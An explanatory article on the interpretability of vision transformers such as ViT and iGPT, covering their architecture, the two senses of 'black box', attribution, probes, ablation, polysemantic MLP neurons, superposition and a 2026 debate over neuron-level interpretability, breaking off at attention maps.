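# Why vision transformers such as ViT and iGPT are called black boxes, and how far they can be explained

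## How ViT and iGPT process an image, and what "black box" means

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into square patches and processing them as a sequence. It is based on the transformer, an architecture that Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017 for machine translation and that language models later adopted. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google, 2020) introduced ViT and showed that, with enough training images, it matches or beats the convolutional networks that dominated computer vision at the time. Earlier that year, *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (Chen, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI) introduced image GPT (iGPT), a transformer that treats an image as one long row of pixels and learns to predict each pixel from the ones before it.

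Researchers often call vision transformers such as ViT and iGPT black boxes because it is hard to say what the numbers inside them do in terms a person could check. This is true even though anyone can download a trained ViT, or most versions of iGPT, and print every one of those numbers. Following one image through each network helps show why.

### ViT: from a photograph to class scores

ViT-B/16, the "Base" model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, divides a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. (In general, an image of height H and width W gives N = HW/P² patches of side P.) Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. The network multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix E to produce another vector of 768 numbers. The two sizes match by coincidence in the Base model; ViT-Large turns the same patches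 into vectors of 1,024 numbers.

A token is the vector that represents one patch as it passes through the network. ViT adds a class token (CLS), which belongs to no patch and from which ViT later computes its prediction. The class token starts as the same learned vector c for every image. The network then adds a learned position vector to each of the 197 tokens, because attention, the next operation, would otherwise treat the patches as an unordered set. Before training, the position vectors carry no information about the layout of the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, nearby patches have similar position vectors, as do patches in the same row or column.

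With P for the table of position vectors, the starting state is

z₀ = [c; x₁E; x₂E; … ; x₁₉₆E] + P

which is a table of 197 rows and 768 columns. It passes through 12 layers. Each layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP block ("MLP" stands for multilayer perceptron, a plain feed-forward network):

z′ₗ = zₗ₋₁ + MSA(LN(zₗ₋₁))

zₗ = z′ₗ + MLP(LN(z′ₗ))

MSA is multi-head self-attention, and LN is layer normalisation, which brings the 768 numbers of each token to a common scale. In both equations, a block computes its output from a normalised copy of the tokens and adds it to the tokens themselves. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The class token's final value is its starting vector plus 12 attention outputs and 12 MLP outputs. One can therefore measure how much a single block added, but this does not capture the block's full effect, because its output also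 changes what all later blocks receive.

Attention blocks are the only place where tokens exchange information. In ViT-B/16 each attention block contains 12 attention heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies every token by three learned matrices to obtain a query q, a key k and a value v, each of 64 numbers, and then computes

A = softmax(qkᵀ / √64), output = Av

The entry of A in row i and column j is large when the query of token i matches the key of token j. The softmax function turns each row into positive weights that sum to 1, and each token receives a weighted average of the values of all 197 tokens. The block then joins the outputs of its 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by another learned matrix. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already draw on most of the image, while others draw mainly on nearby patches, and that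 the distance over which heads combine information increases with depth.

An MLP block processes each token separately, with the same weights for all of them. It widens a token t from 768 to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function called GELU, and narrows the result to 768 again:

MLP(t) = GELU(tW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

GELU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. Each layer has about 2.4 million weights in its attention block and 4.7 million in its MLP block, counting only the matrices. Over 12 layers, the MLP blocks hold roughly 57 million of the model's 86 million parameters.

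After the last layer, ViT normalises the class token and passes it to a classification head, which computes one score per class. The head is a small MLP during the initial large-scale training. To fine-tune on a smaller dataset, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced it with a single linear layer and usually raised the image resolution (at 384 by 384 pixels, the same model handles 576 patches). The head receives only the class token, so patches can affect the prediction only by passing information to that token through attention. The last MLP block's changes to the patch tokens therefore have no effect on the prediction.

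### iGPT: from a row of pixels to the next pixel

iGPT has no patches. Chen and colleagues wanted to apply GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, to images with as few changes as possible, and GPT-2 expects a sequence of symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The obstacle is length. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel would make a sequence of 150,528 symbols, and the memory that attention needs grows with the square of the length.

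iGPT solves this with two reductions. First, it shrinks the image to 32 by 32, 48 by 48 or 64 by 64 pixels. Chen and colleagues went no lower because earlier work had found that people's accuracy at classifying images drops rapidly below 32 by 32. Second, it replaces each pixel with an entry from a 9-bit palette (2⁹ = 512 colours), which they built by running k-means, a clustering algorithm, on pixel values. Each pixel then needs one symbol instead of three, so the sequence is a third as long. The smallest version of the photograph is now a list of 1,024 palette numbers, and its attention tables are more than 20,000 times smaller than the original's would have been.

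The list runs in raster order, row by row from the top left, so in a 32 by 32 image the pixel directly above the current one lies 32 places back. Each palette number selects a learned vector, which becomes the token for that pixel, and a learned position vector joins it as in ViT. The layers follow the same two equations as above. One thing differs inside the attention blocks: a mask sets to zero every weight from a pixel to the pixels that come after it. The token at position i thus depends only on pixels 1 to i, and from it the final layer computes a probability for each of the 512 colours at position i + 1. Training maximises the probability of the whole image,

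p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

or equivalently minimises the sum of the negative logarithms. A pixel whose true colour received a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to that sum, and one whose colour received 0.01 adds about 4.6.

Chen and colleagues trained iGPT in four sizes. The text of their paper gives iGPT-L "1.4M" parameters, which is a misprint. Their results table lists 1,362 million, and OpenAI's summary of the work has 1.4 billion.

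| Model | Tokens per image | Layers | Width of a token | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 197 | 12 | 768 | 86 million |
| iGPT-S | 1,024 | 24 | 512 | 76 million |
| iGPT-M | 1,024 | 36 | 1,024 | 455 million |
| iGPT-L | 1,024 or 2,304 | 48 | 1,536 | 1.4 billion |
| iGPT-XL | 4,096 | 60 | 3,072 | 6.8 billion |

This training uses no class labels, and iGPT has neither a class token nor class scores. To classify images with iGPT, Chen and colleagues averaged a layer's tokens and trained a separate classifier on the average. When explaining a ViT's output, one can ask what produced the score for a named category such as "husky". iGPT instead outputs a distribution over palette colours, which reflects whatever the network has learned about huskies only indirectly.

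### Two related models: CLIP and DINOv2

Much of the research on explaining ViTs uses models that have the same architecture but are trained differently. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), by Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pairs of images and captions, so that each image's vector ends up close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. Three of CLIP's image encoders are ViTs (B/32, B/16 and L/14). Because images and text share one vector space, CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing its vector with those of the written class names.

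DINOv2 is a family of ViTs that Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained on 142 million images without labels or captions. A "student" network learns to match the outputs of a slowly changing "teacher" network on other crops of the same image and on patches hidden from the student. They then used the largest model, which has 1.1 billion parameters, to train the smaller ones.

### Two senses of "black box"

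In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls a model a black box if its owner keeps it secret or if it is a function "too complicated for any human to comprehend". Rudin's example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. A very simple model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts about as well as COMPAS, so a secret model may be simple enough for a person to follow.

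Debates about auditing mostly concern secrecy. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as only the ability to choose inputs and observe outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the intermediate values computed for a given input), the gradients, and the ability to train the model further. By this definition, ViT is a white box, since Dosovitskiy and colleagues released trained models along with their code. Three of the four iGPT models are also white boxes, because OpenAI's *image-gpt* repository provides the weights of iGPT-S, M and L, each at four stages of training. The download script has no option for iGPT-XL.

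Someone with full access to a network can measure its internal values, but there are too many to read. For a single photograph, ViT-B/16 computes about 5.6 million attention weights and 7.3 million values in the hidden layers of its MLP blocks. A person could print all of them and still not know why the model classified the photograph as a husky. This is the second sense of "black box", access without understanding, and the one that matters for ViT and iGPT.

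Writers call ViTs black boxes for different reasons. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, object that engineers arrived at the transformer by trial, without a mathematical account of what each layer should achieve. As a result, they write, the relation between the data and the learned representation "largely remains a mysterious black box". They call their own network, CRATE, a "white box" because they derived its layers from a stated objective. The label does not refer to whether the weights are public. Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, focus on tracing how a trained model reaches a particular prediction, and conclude that "standard ViTs remain opaque".

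*Thermodynamics-inspired Explanations of Artificial Intelligence* (Mehdi and Tiwary, 2024) puts it bluntly when it states that "Per construction, ViTs are black-box models." This is right in a limited sense. The construction fixes every operation, and the equations above leave out nothing essential. But training sets the 86 million numbers, and its objective rewards only correct class scores, not intermediate values that match concepts people have names for. Whether some of these values match such concepts anyway has to be tested by experiment, because the construction doesn't determine it.

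### Three questions an explanation can answer

Mehdi and Tiwary explained one prediction of a ViT using only its inputs and outputs, although they had trained the network themselves and could have examined any part of it. They fine-tuned the ViT on photographs of celebrities' faces and chose an image for which it predicted "Eyeglasses" with a probability of 0.998. They then made many copies of the image and, in each copy, reduced a random selection of the 196 patches to their average colours. They fitted a linear model to the network's outputs on these copies, which gave each patch a weight. The version of this model they judged best used only three patches.

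It answers the first of three questions, namely which parts of the image mattered. Scores of this kind are called attributions. Three patches around the eyes would be reassuring, because they would suggest that the network did not rely on the background. But they would not show whether the network responds to the frame, to reflections on the lenses or to a shadow on the nose. Rudin gives a clearer example, in which the maps of important regions for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one photograph of a dog, so the map cannot explain why the network would choose one label over the other.

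A second question is what the network's internal states represent. In the eyeglasses example, one might take the token for a patch over the left lens after layer 6 and ask whether its 768 numbers encode "thin dark curve", "glass", "part of a face" or something without a name.

The third question is what computation turned one state into the next. Suppose the token encodes "thin dark curve" after layer 5 and "spectacle frame" after layer 6. An explanation would then have to find, in the weights, the heads that brought in information from neighbouring patches and the part of the MLP block that combined it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, points out that popular methods describe the states before and after a mechanism but not the mechanism itself.

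The same review distinguishes research on why a model made a particular decision from research on how it solves a whole class of problems. Attribution is research of the first kind. The questions about states and computations usually belong to the second, because a mechanism the model uses on one photograph is of little interest unless the model also uses it on others.

### Terms for parts and tests

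A neuron is one coordinate of the widened hidden layer in an MLP block. ViT-B/16 has 3,072 neurons in each layer and 36,864 in total. Each neuron multiplies the 768 numbers of a token by its own 768 weights, sums the products, applies GELU, and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to the result. For example, a neuron might have high values on patches with vertical stripes and values near zero on other patches.

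Neurons often don't have a single meaning of this kind, so researchers speak of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations rather than as a single neuron. If a direction u stands for "fur", the product t · u measures how strongly the token t represents fur, even when no individual coordinate of t tracks it. Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature. The working notion is still useful, and it allows for superposition, in which a network stores more features than its activation space has dimensions.

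To test whether a state contains some information, researchers train a linear probe, a linear classifier that takes the network's activations as input. For example, to find out whether the class token after layer 6 distinguishes indoor from outdoor scenes, they label a few thousand photographs, record the token's 768 numbers for each, and fit 768 weights and a constant. High accuracy on new photographs means that the information is present in a form a linear classifier can use. The network itself may not use it, because a probe detects only correlation. The classifiers that Chen and colleagues trained on averaged iGPT tokens were also linear probes.

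Ablation tests whether the network uses a component by removing the component's output, or replacing it with its average over many images, and observing what changes. If replacing one attention head's output lowers the "Eyeglasses" score from 0.998 to 0.6 and leaves the "Smiling" score unchanged, the head plays some part in detecting glasses. But ablation can put the network into states that never occurred in training, and this may cause some of the drop.

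An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of the COMPAS tool, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of a tool that doesn't use it. Matching outputs are therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

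Rudin argues that no explanation of a black box can be fully faithful, because a fully faithful explanation would replace the model. This is hard to dispute as a point about perfect fidelity, but Sharkey and colleagues set a less demanding standard. They hold that someone understands a network's decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or change it as intended. A partial explanation can meet this standard, and experiments can test whether it does. For example, if three patches are supposed to account for the score for "Eyeglasses", researchers can cover those patches and check whether the score drops sharply, then cover three others and check whether it stays about the same.

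## Why the MLP blocks resist explanation

Two thirds of ViT-B/16's parameters are in its MLP blocks, which researchers usually find harder to explain than attention. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) states the common view that, in language models, an attention layer computes a relation between tokens that a person can usually interpret directly, whereas the neurons of an MLP are "densely entangled" and fire for unrelated inputs. On the surface, the same contrast holds for ViT. Most entries of an attention table link two places in the photograph, but nothing comparable shows what an MLP neuron, such as neuron 1,407 of layer 6, represents.

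### What one block computes

Leaving out the two constant vectors, the block is

MLP(x) = GELU(x W_in) W_out

where x is a normalised token and each column of W_in belongs to one neuron. Multiplying x by column j gives the neuron's pre-activation hⱼ, which is large when x points in the same direction as that column.

GELU then acts on each of the 3,072 pre-activations separately. It computes GELU(h) = h · Φ(h), where Φ(h) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below h. It maps 2 to 1.95, 0 to 0, and −2 to −0.05, and its minimum is about −0.17. The output aⱼ is the neuron's activation.

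With wⱼ for row j of W_out, the block's output is a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₃₀₇₂w₃₀₇₂

Some researchers treat the columns of W_in as the keys of a memory and the rows of W_out as its values. Without GELU, the two matrices could be multiplied into a single 768 by 768 matrix, and the block would apply the same linear map to every token. The nonlinearity makes the block useful but also hard to summarise.

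W_in and W_out each hold 768 × 3,072 weights, as many as the attention block's four 768 × 768 matrices (for queries, keys, values and the output) combined. Reading the 7.3 million neuron activations for one photograph at one per second would take 84 days nonstop. iGPT-L produces about 302 million for a single 32 × 32 pixel image, assuming its MLP blocks use the same fourfold widening, which is consistent with its parameter count.

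The activations of an MLP block are hard to interpret because each is identified by a layer, a neuron number and a patch, and only the patch means anything to a person. The number of activations alone would not make them opaque, since even seven million temperature readings are easy to work with if each has a place and a date attached.

### Inputs without names

ViT's embedding matrix E acts directly on pixels. Each of its columns has the shape of a patch, so it can be displayed as a small image. In *Vision Transformer Visualization*, Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022) multiplied such filters with patches of various photographs. Filter 714 brought out elephants and fish, and filter 732 brought out dogs and cats. They judged the results by eye, and their "neurons" are coordinates of a token, not hidden units of an MLP block. Still, the results suggest that even a filter we can view directly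 need not correspond to one kind of object.

Deeper in the network, there is nothing comparable to look at. The input to the MLP block of layer 8 is the normalised sum of a patch embedding, a position vector, eight attention outputs and seven MLP outputs, and the attention outputs contain information from all over the image. Suppose a neuron in this block has a weight of 0.03 on coordinate 512. The weight is exact and public, but nobody has said what coordinate 512 stands for. Interpreting the neuron requires first interpreting its inputs, which depend on the neurons of earlier layers.

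Researchers studying language models can start with a vocabulary of some 50,000 entries when they name features. Joseph and Nanda, in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, point out that vision has no standard dictionary. A yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". The 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to train and test many image classifiers, serve as a makeshift dictionary but leave out most of what a photograph contains. ImageNet has no class for "left edge of a wing against the sky", for example, although a network could well use such a feature.

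### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) shows an example from the last layer of a DINOv2 model, a unit whose most strongly activating images have no common subject. The paper's running illustration is a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. If such a unit is active on a patch, we can't tell from its activation which of the three the network has detected.

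DUNE tries to separate the meanings without changing the model. It collects the tokens that activate a unit most strongly and calculates how much each unit in the preceding layer contributed for each token (its activation times the connecting weight). A clustering algorithm then groups tokens with similar contributions. If dogs and oceans activate the unit through different units in the preceding layer, their tokens end up in different groups. DUNE replaces the unit with one subunit per group, gives each subunit the weights that matter for its group, and splits weights that don't clearly belong to one group equally among the subunits.

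The subunits' values always add up to the original pre-activation, so the model's outputs stay the same. But the values add up this way only before the nonlinearity. Suppose the dog subunit has a value of 2 and the ocean subunit has a value of −1.5. The original neuron receives 0.5, which GELU turns into 0.35. Applying GELU to the two parts separately would give 1.95 and −0.10, or 1.85 in total. The split shows where a neuron's input comes from, but the neuron's output still depends on how the meanings combine.

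Polysemantic neurons may be more of a problem in ViTs than in convolutional networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes ViTs as more polysemantic, and its human raters found raw neurons harder to interpret than features from a sparse dictionary. But its dictionaries describe the residual stream, so the "neurons" in this comparison are probably coordinates of that stream rather than hidden units of MLP blocks.

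### More features than dimensions

The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022. A small example with three features in two dimensions shows how it works. Let A, B and C stand for "fur", "wheel" and "water", and give each a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores a feature by adding the feature's direction to the state, and reads it by taking the dot product of the state with that direction. If only fur is present, the state is (1, 0), and the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. They should be 1, 0 and 0, so the overlap between directions has produced two errors. A ReLU, a simpler relative of GELU, removes both errors because it sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

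| Features present | Readouts for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, and B at strength 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are present, both readouts fall to half strength. If the wheel is faint, its readout disappears. If all three are present, the state is (0, 0), the same as for an empty image. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur together. Most patches in most photographs contain no fur, wheel or water, so images plausibly meet this condition.

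GELU has the same effect, but less cleanly. It turns 1, −0.5 and −0.5 into 0.84, −0.15 and −0.15. Larger weights help. If the network first multiplies the readouts by four, GELU gives 4.00, −0.05 and −0.05.

The coordinates of this small space are polysemantic. The first one is 1 for fur and −0.5 for both wheel and water, so it varies with all three. The first step of an MLP block resembles the readout in the example, because W_in applies 3,072 directions to a space of 768 dimensions. At most 768 directions in that space can be mutually perpendicular, so the neurons' input directions must overlap. Whether they pack unrelated features together, as in the example, depends on the trained weights and can't be determined from the number of directions alone.

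Polysemanticity can also arise without superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats polysemanticity as an observation and superposition as one possible explanation for it. Suppose two features in two dimensions have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both coordinates respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so each feature can be read out without error. A researcher only needs to find the right axes in this case, whereas with superposition no choice of axes is enough, because there are more features than axes.

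### Effects that depend on context

Even if every feature had a known direction, a feature's contribution through a neuron would depend on the rest of the token. Suppose "speckled texture" adds 1 to a neuron's pre-activation. If the rest of the token has brought the pre-activation to 1, the texture raises it to 2, and the activation grows from 0.84 to 1.95. If the rest of the token has brought it to −3, the texture raises it to −2, and the activation falls from −0.004 to −0.05. The same texture therefore raises the activation by 1.11 on one patch and lowers it by 0.04 on another.

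Attention is also nonlinear because of its softmax. But once the attention weights for an image are known, the block's output is a weighted sum of the values, so one can state how much each token contributed. In an MLP block, there is no unique way to state how much each input feature contributed to each of the 3,072 activations. If two features each add 1 to a pre-activation that starts at −1, whichever is added first raises the activation by 0.16 and the other raises it by 0.84, so any way of dividing the total between them is a convention.

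### Effects that pass through later layers

A neuron's influence on the prediction is also hard to trace forwards, because anything it adds to a patch token has to reach the class token through later attention blocks. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) separates three kinds of effect that neurons have in CLIP's image encoders.

The direct effect is what a neuron adds to the class token, carried straight to the output. In CLIP, the direct effects of the MLP layers are close to constant from image to image, so they reveal little. The indirect effect is the total change in the output after ordinary ablation. Its weakness as a measure is that many neurons encode the same concept and later layers partly compensate for the loss. The second-order effect lies in between. It counts only what flows from the neuron through one later attention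 head and from there directly to the output:

φ = sum over later heads and all tokens i of (pᵢ · αᵢ) · (P W_VO w)

Here pᵢ is the neuron's activation on token i, αᵢ is the attention weight from the class token to token i in that head, and w is the neuron's output vector. W_VO combines the head's value and output matrices, and P projects the result into the space that CLIP's images and texts share. Only the first bracket depends on the image. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which Gandelsman and colleagues treat separately.)

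In CLIP's ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers, they replaced all of a layer's second-order effects with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet images. Accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10. For layer 9 it fell to 29.6%, whereas replacing the activations themselves left it at 52.3%. Cutting one set of paths did more harm than cutting all of them because the second-order test holds the rest of the network fixed, while in an ordinary ablation the later layers react and repair part of the damage. So the 29.6% measures how much information normally takes this route, but it does not predict how the network would perform if it lost these neurons.

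Each neuron's second-order effect was significant on fewer than 2% of images. The effect also stayed close to one direction in the shared space of images and texts, and replacing it with a multiple of that direction barely reduced accuracy. Gandelsman and colleagues could therefore describe each neuron in words by approximating its direction as a weighted sum of text vectors. For neuron 2914 of layer 9, the leading words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". A vehicle theme would cover all of these except "cirrus", a type of cloud. These four words are also only part of the description, because the model came near its original accuracy only when each neuron was reconstructed from 128 descriptions.

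Gandelsman and colleagues tested whether such mixtures come from the network or from the method of description by using them to fool CLIP. They looked for words that the relevant neurons associated with a wrong class, had a language model write image descriptions around these words, and passed the descriptions to an image generator. Out of 100 generated pictures of dogs, CLIP classified an average of 22.7 as deer, compared with 0.3 when they chose the neurons at random. For horses and cars, the method fooled CLIP only 5.3 times in 100, so the overlaps are real but usually too weak to change CLIP's classification.

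The formula tracks a neuron's effect only through the values of later attention heads. A neuron can also change the queries and keys, which alters where later heads attend, or change the input of neurons in later MLP blocks. Gandelsman and colleagues did not analyse either effect. They give the example of a "dog" neuron that may fail to activate because another neuron has written "frog" into the same token.

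### Images that excite a single neuron

However, there is evidence that MLP neurons are the most readable part of a ViT. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) used feature visualisation, a technique developed on convolutional networks. It starts with random noise and changes the pixels step by step, following the gradient, to make a chosen coordinate as active as possible. For coordinate i in layer l, they maximised the sum of its values over all patches.

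On its own, this procedure tends to produce fine-grained noise that activates the coordinate but means nothing to a person. They therefore added a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels. At each step they also shifted the image slightly, changed its colours at random and added noise, so that only patterns robust to these changes would emerge. Next to each finished image they placed the ImageNet photographs that activated the coordinate most, with a map of the patches where it was active.

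Ghiasi and colleagues applied their visualisation method to 38 models, including several ViT variants. The method failed on the keys, queries and values of the attention blocks, where it produced high-frequency patterns that looked much the same in early and deep layers. It produced recognisable images for the hidden neurons of the MLP blocks, measured after GELU. For one neuron in layer 5 of ViT-B/16, the image looked like gravel. The photograph that activated this neuron most showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and the neuron was active on the pebbles but not on the lizard. Neurons in early layers responded most to edges and textures, and those in deep layers to whole objects, such as shopping carts. In CLIP, some neurons responded to more abstract themes, including music and death.

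They suggest that width explains the difference. Keys, queries and values hold a lot of information in only 768 numbers, so each number ends up with several meanings. The hidden layer of the MLP block has 3,072, which gives the network space to store features separately. In the three-feature example, the network would use the wide layer to separate the features that the narrow layer had combined.

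The nonlinearity is another possible explanation. Applying the same rotation R to an attention head's queries and keys leaves every attention weight unchanged, since (qR)(kR)ᵀ = qkᵀ, and the output matrix can undo a rotation of the values. The individual coordinates of these vectors therefore have no special role. GELU, by contrast, acts on each hidden neuron separately, so rotating the hidden layer would change what the block computes. Training can therefore favor features that line up with single neurons, whatever the layer's width. The experiment compares a wide layer that has a nonlinearity with narrow ones that don't, so its results can't separate the effect of width from that of the nonlinearity.

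Feature visualisation also shows only the extreme end of a neuron's range. The gravel image shows what would drive the neuron to its maximum, and the photographs beside it are the top few out of many thousands. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a study of language models, suggests how much this can hide. It compared neurons with the units of transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP block, by testing how well one can tell the inputs of one unit from those of another. Neurons did about as well as transcoder units on the strongest activations alone, but noticeably worse when the samples came from the whole range. A neuron's weaker activations formed several separate groups, each coherent in itself.

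Similar evidence comes from AlexNet, a convolutional image network from 2012. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that explanations of AlexNet based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

### The dispute of 2026

In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reported that MLP neurons can be used to describe a language model's computation as sparsely as learned dictionaries can. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped discover some of the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons, went much further. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Cammarata presents as a working hypothesis, argues that the field misread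 those neurons.

Much of the early evidence came from InceptionV1, a convolutional image network. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements that had since become standard, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds, but they did not mix unrelated things to save space.

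Superposition and Cammarata's account differ mainly over what a network does when it has more features than dimensions. If it has only two dimensions for fur, wheels and water, superposition predicts that it represents all three, using directions that are not perpendicular. On Cammarata's account, it would merge the most similar features or leave one out. A merged "car" neuron is vague, but a person can understand it without first training a second network to separate its features.

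For language models, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, gave similar results. Many neurons that look polysemantic started with one meaning and added related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata concedes that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one regards as a single thing.

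In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give a reason to disregard weak activations. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on every pass, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have a single function or one that far outweighs the others, although they accept that some are truly polysemantic.

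In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published in November for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. Their opening example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It is polysemantic in its inputs but not in its output, because it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

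The first critical reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested sparsity on a wider range of models. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open language models must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and inneratom-ai suspects that this routing makes neurons look more selective than they are. inneratom-ai did not test the 90% figure.

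None of these numbers describes a vision transformer. InceptionV1 is convolutional, and Qwen, Kimi, Llama and Gemma are language models. The methods would also have to be adapted. The hidden neurons of many current language models multiply two signals and can take large values of either sign, which is why they are described as having two poles. A GELU neuron in ViT-B/16 cannot fall below −0.17, so it has in effect one pole. Shone and Dunlap's test needs a way to express a neuron's output in words, and a ViT trained only on class labels provides at most 1,000 class names. CLIP would be a better candidate because it has a text encoder. Gandelsman and colleagues looked at the outputs of CLIP's neurons, as Shone and Dunlap did in their models, and still found unrelated concepts in one neuron. But they described every neuron by a long list of texts, which may make a neuron look mixed when a better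 description would show a common theme. Bağcı and colleagues found their mixed DINOv2 unit by looking at its inputs, so a neuron like the "John" one would have looked just as mixed to them.

### A labelled neuron and an explained block

If someone repeated Cammarata's audit on ViT-B/16 and could label nine neurons in ten, we would be much closer to knowing what the hidden layer represents, but we would not yet know what the block computes. The label "gravel" describes when a neuron is active. To explain the computation, we would also need to know which properties of the token W_in combined to detect gravel, and what the neuron's output vector changes in the residual stream.

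*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* also notes that researchers call a unit monosemantic if it fires on a coherent set of inputs, if a short description fits it, or if it plays a single causal role. A unit can meet one of these criteria and fail another. The "John" neuron doesn't fire on a coherent set of inputs, but its output plays a single causal role. The gravel neuron's strongest inputs are coherent, but nobody has tested its causal role.

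The neurons' outputs also add together. If the gravel neuron adds 0.8 in the direction of "outdoors" and a neuron for grey carpet, weakly active on the same patch, adds −0.7, the block as a whole adds 0.1. Both labels may be correct, but neither is enough to predict that total. The sum is easy with two neurons, but a model uses far more. According to inneratom-ai, the smallest Gemma 3 model has about 37,000 neurons, almost the same number as ViT-B/16, and needs about 14,000 of them for each token. If ViT-B/16 needed the same share, an account of one photograph would involve 2.8 million labelled activations. Labels would help a person search that list, but someone would still have to find the few regularities that make most of it redundant.

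One way to test a neuron's label is to predict the neuron's activations from it. Tigges and colleagues gave a language model a neuron's written description and had it predict the activations token by token. For strong activations, replacing the real values with these predictions reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. To test a whole ViT block, one would predict the activations of all 3,072 neurons on new photographs from their descriptions, pass the predicted values through W_out, and check whether the class scores stay about the same. This test is much harder to pass than the single-neuron one, because all 3,072 prediction errors add up in the same 768 numbers.

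## Attributing a prediction to parts of the image

Attribution methods score the parts of an image by their contribution to one prediction. This is a more modest goal than explaining an MLP block, because it doesn't require labeling any of ViT-B/16's neurons. But the MLP blocks still affect the prediction, and attribution methods differ greatly in how they handle them.

### Attention maps and rollout

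Attention weights are the easiest scores to obtain. In the last layer of ViT-B/16, the class token's row in each attention table contains one weight for every patch. Laid over the photograph as a 14 by 14 grid, these weights often outline the main object. The patches with high weights did not necessarily decide the prediction, even though the classification head receives only the class token.

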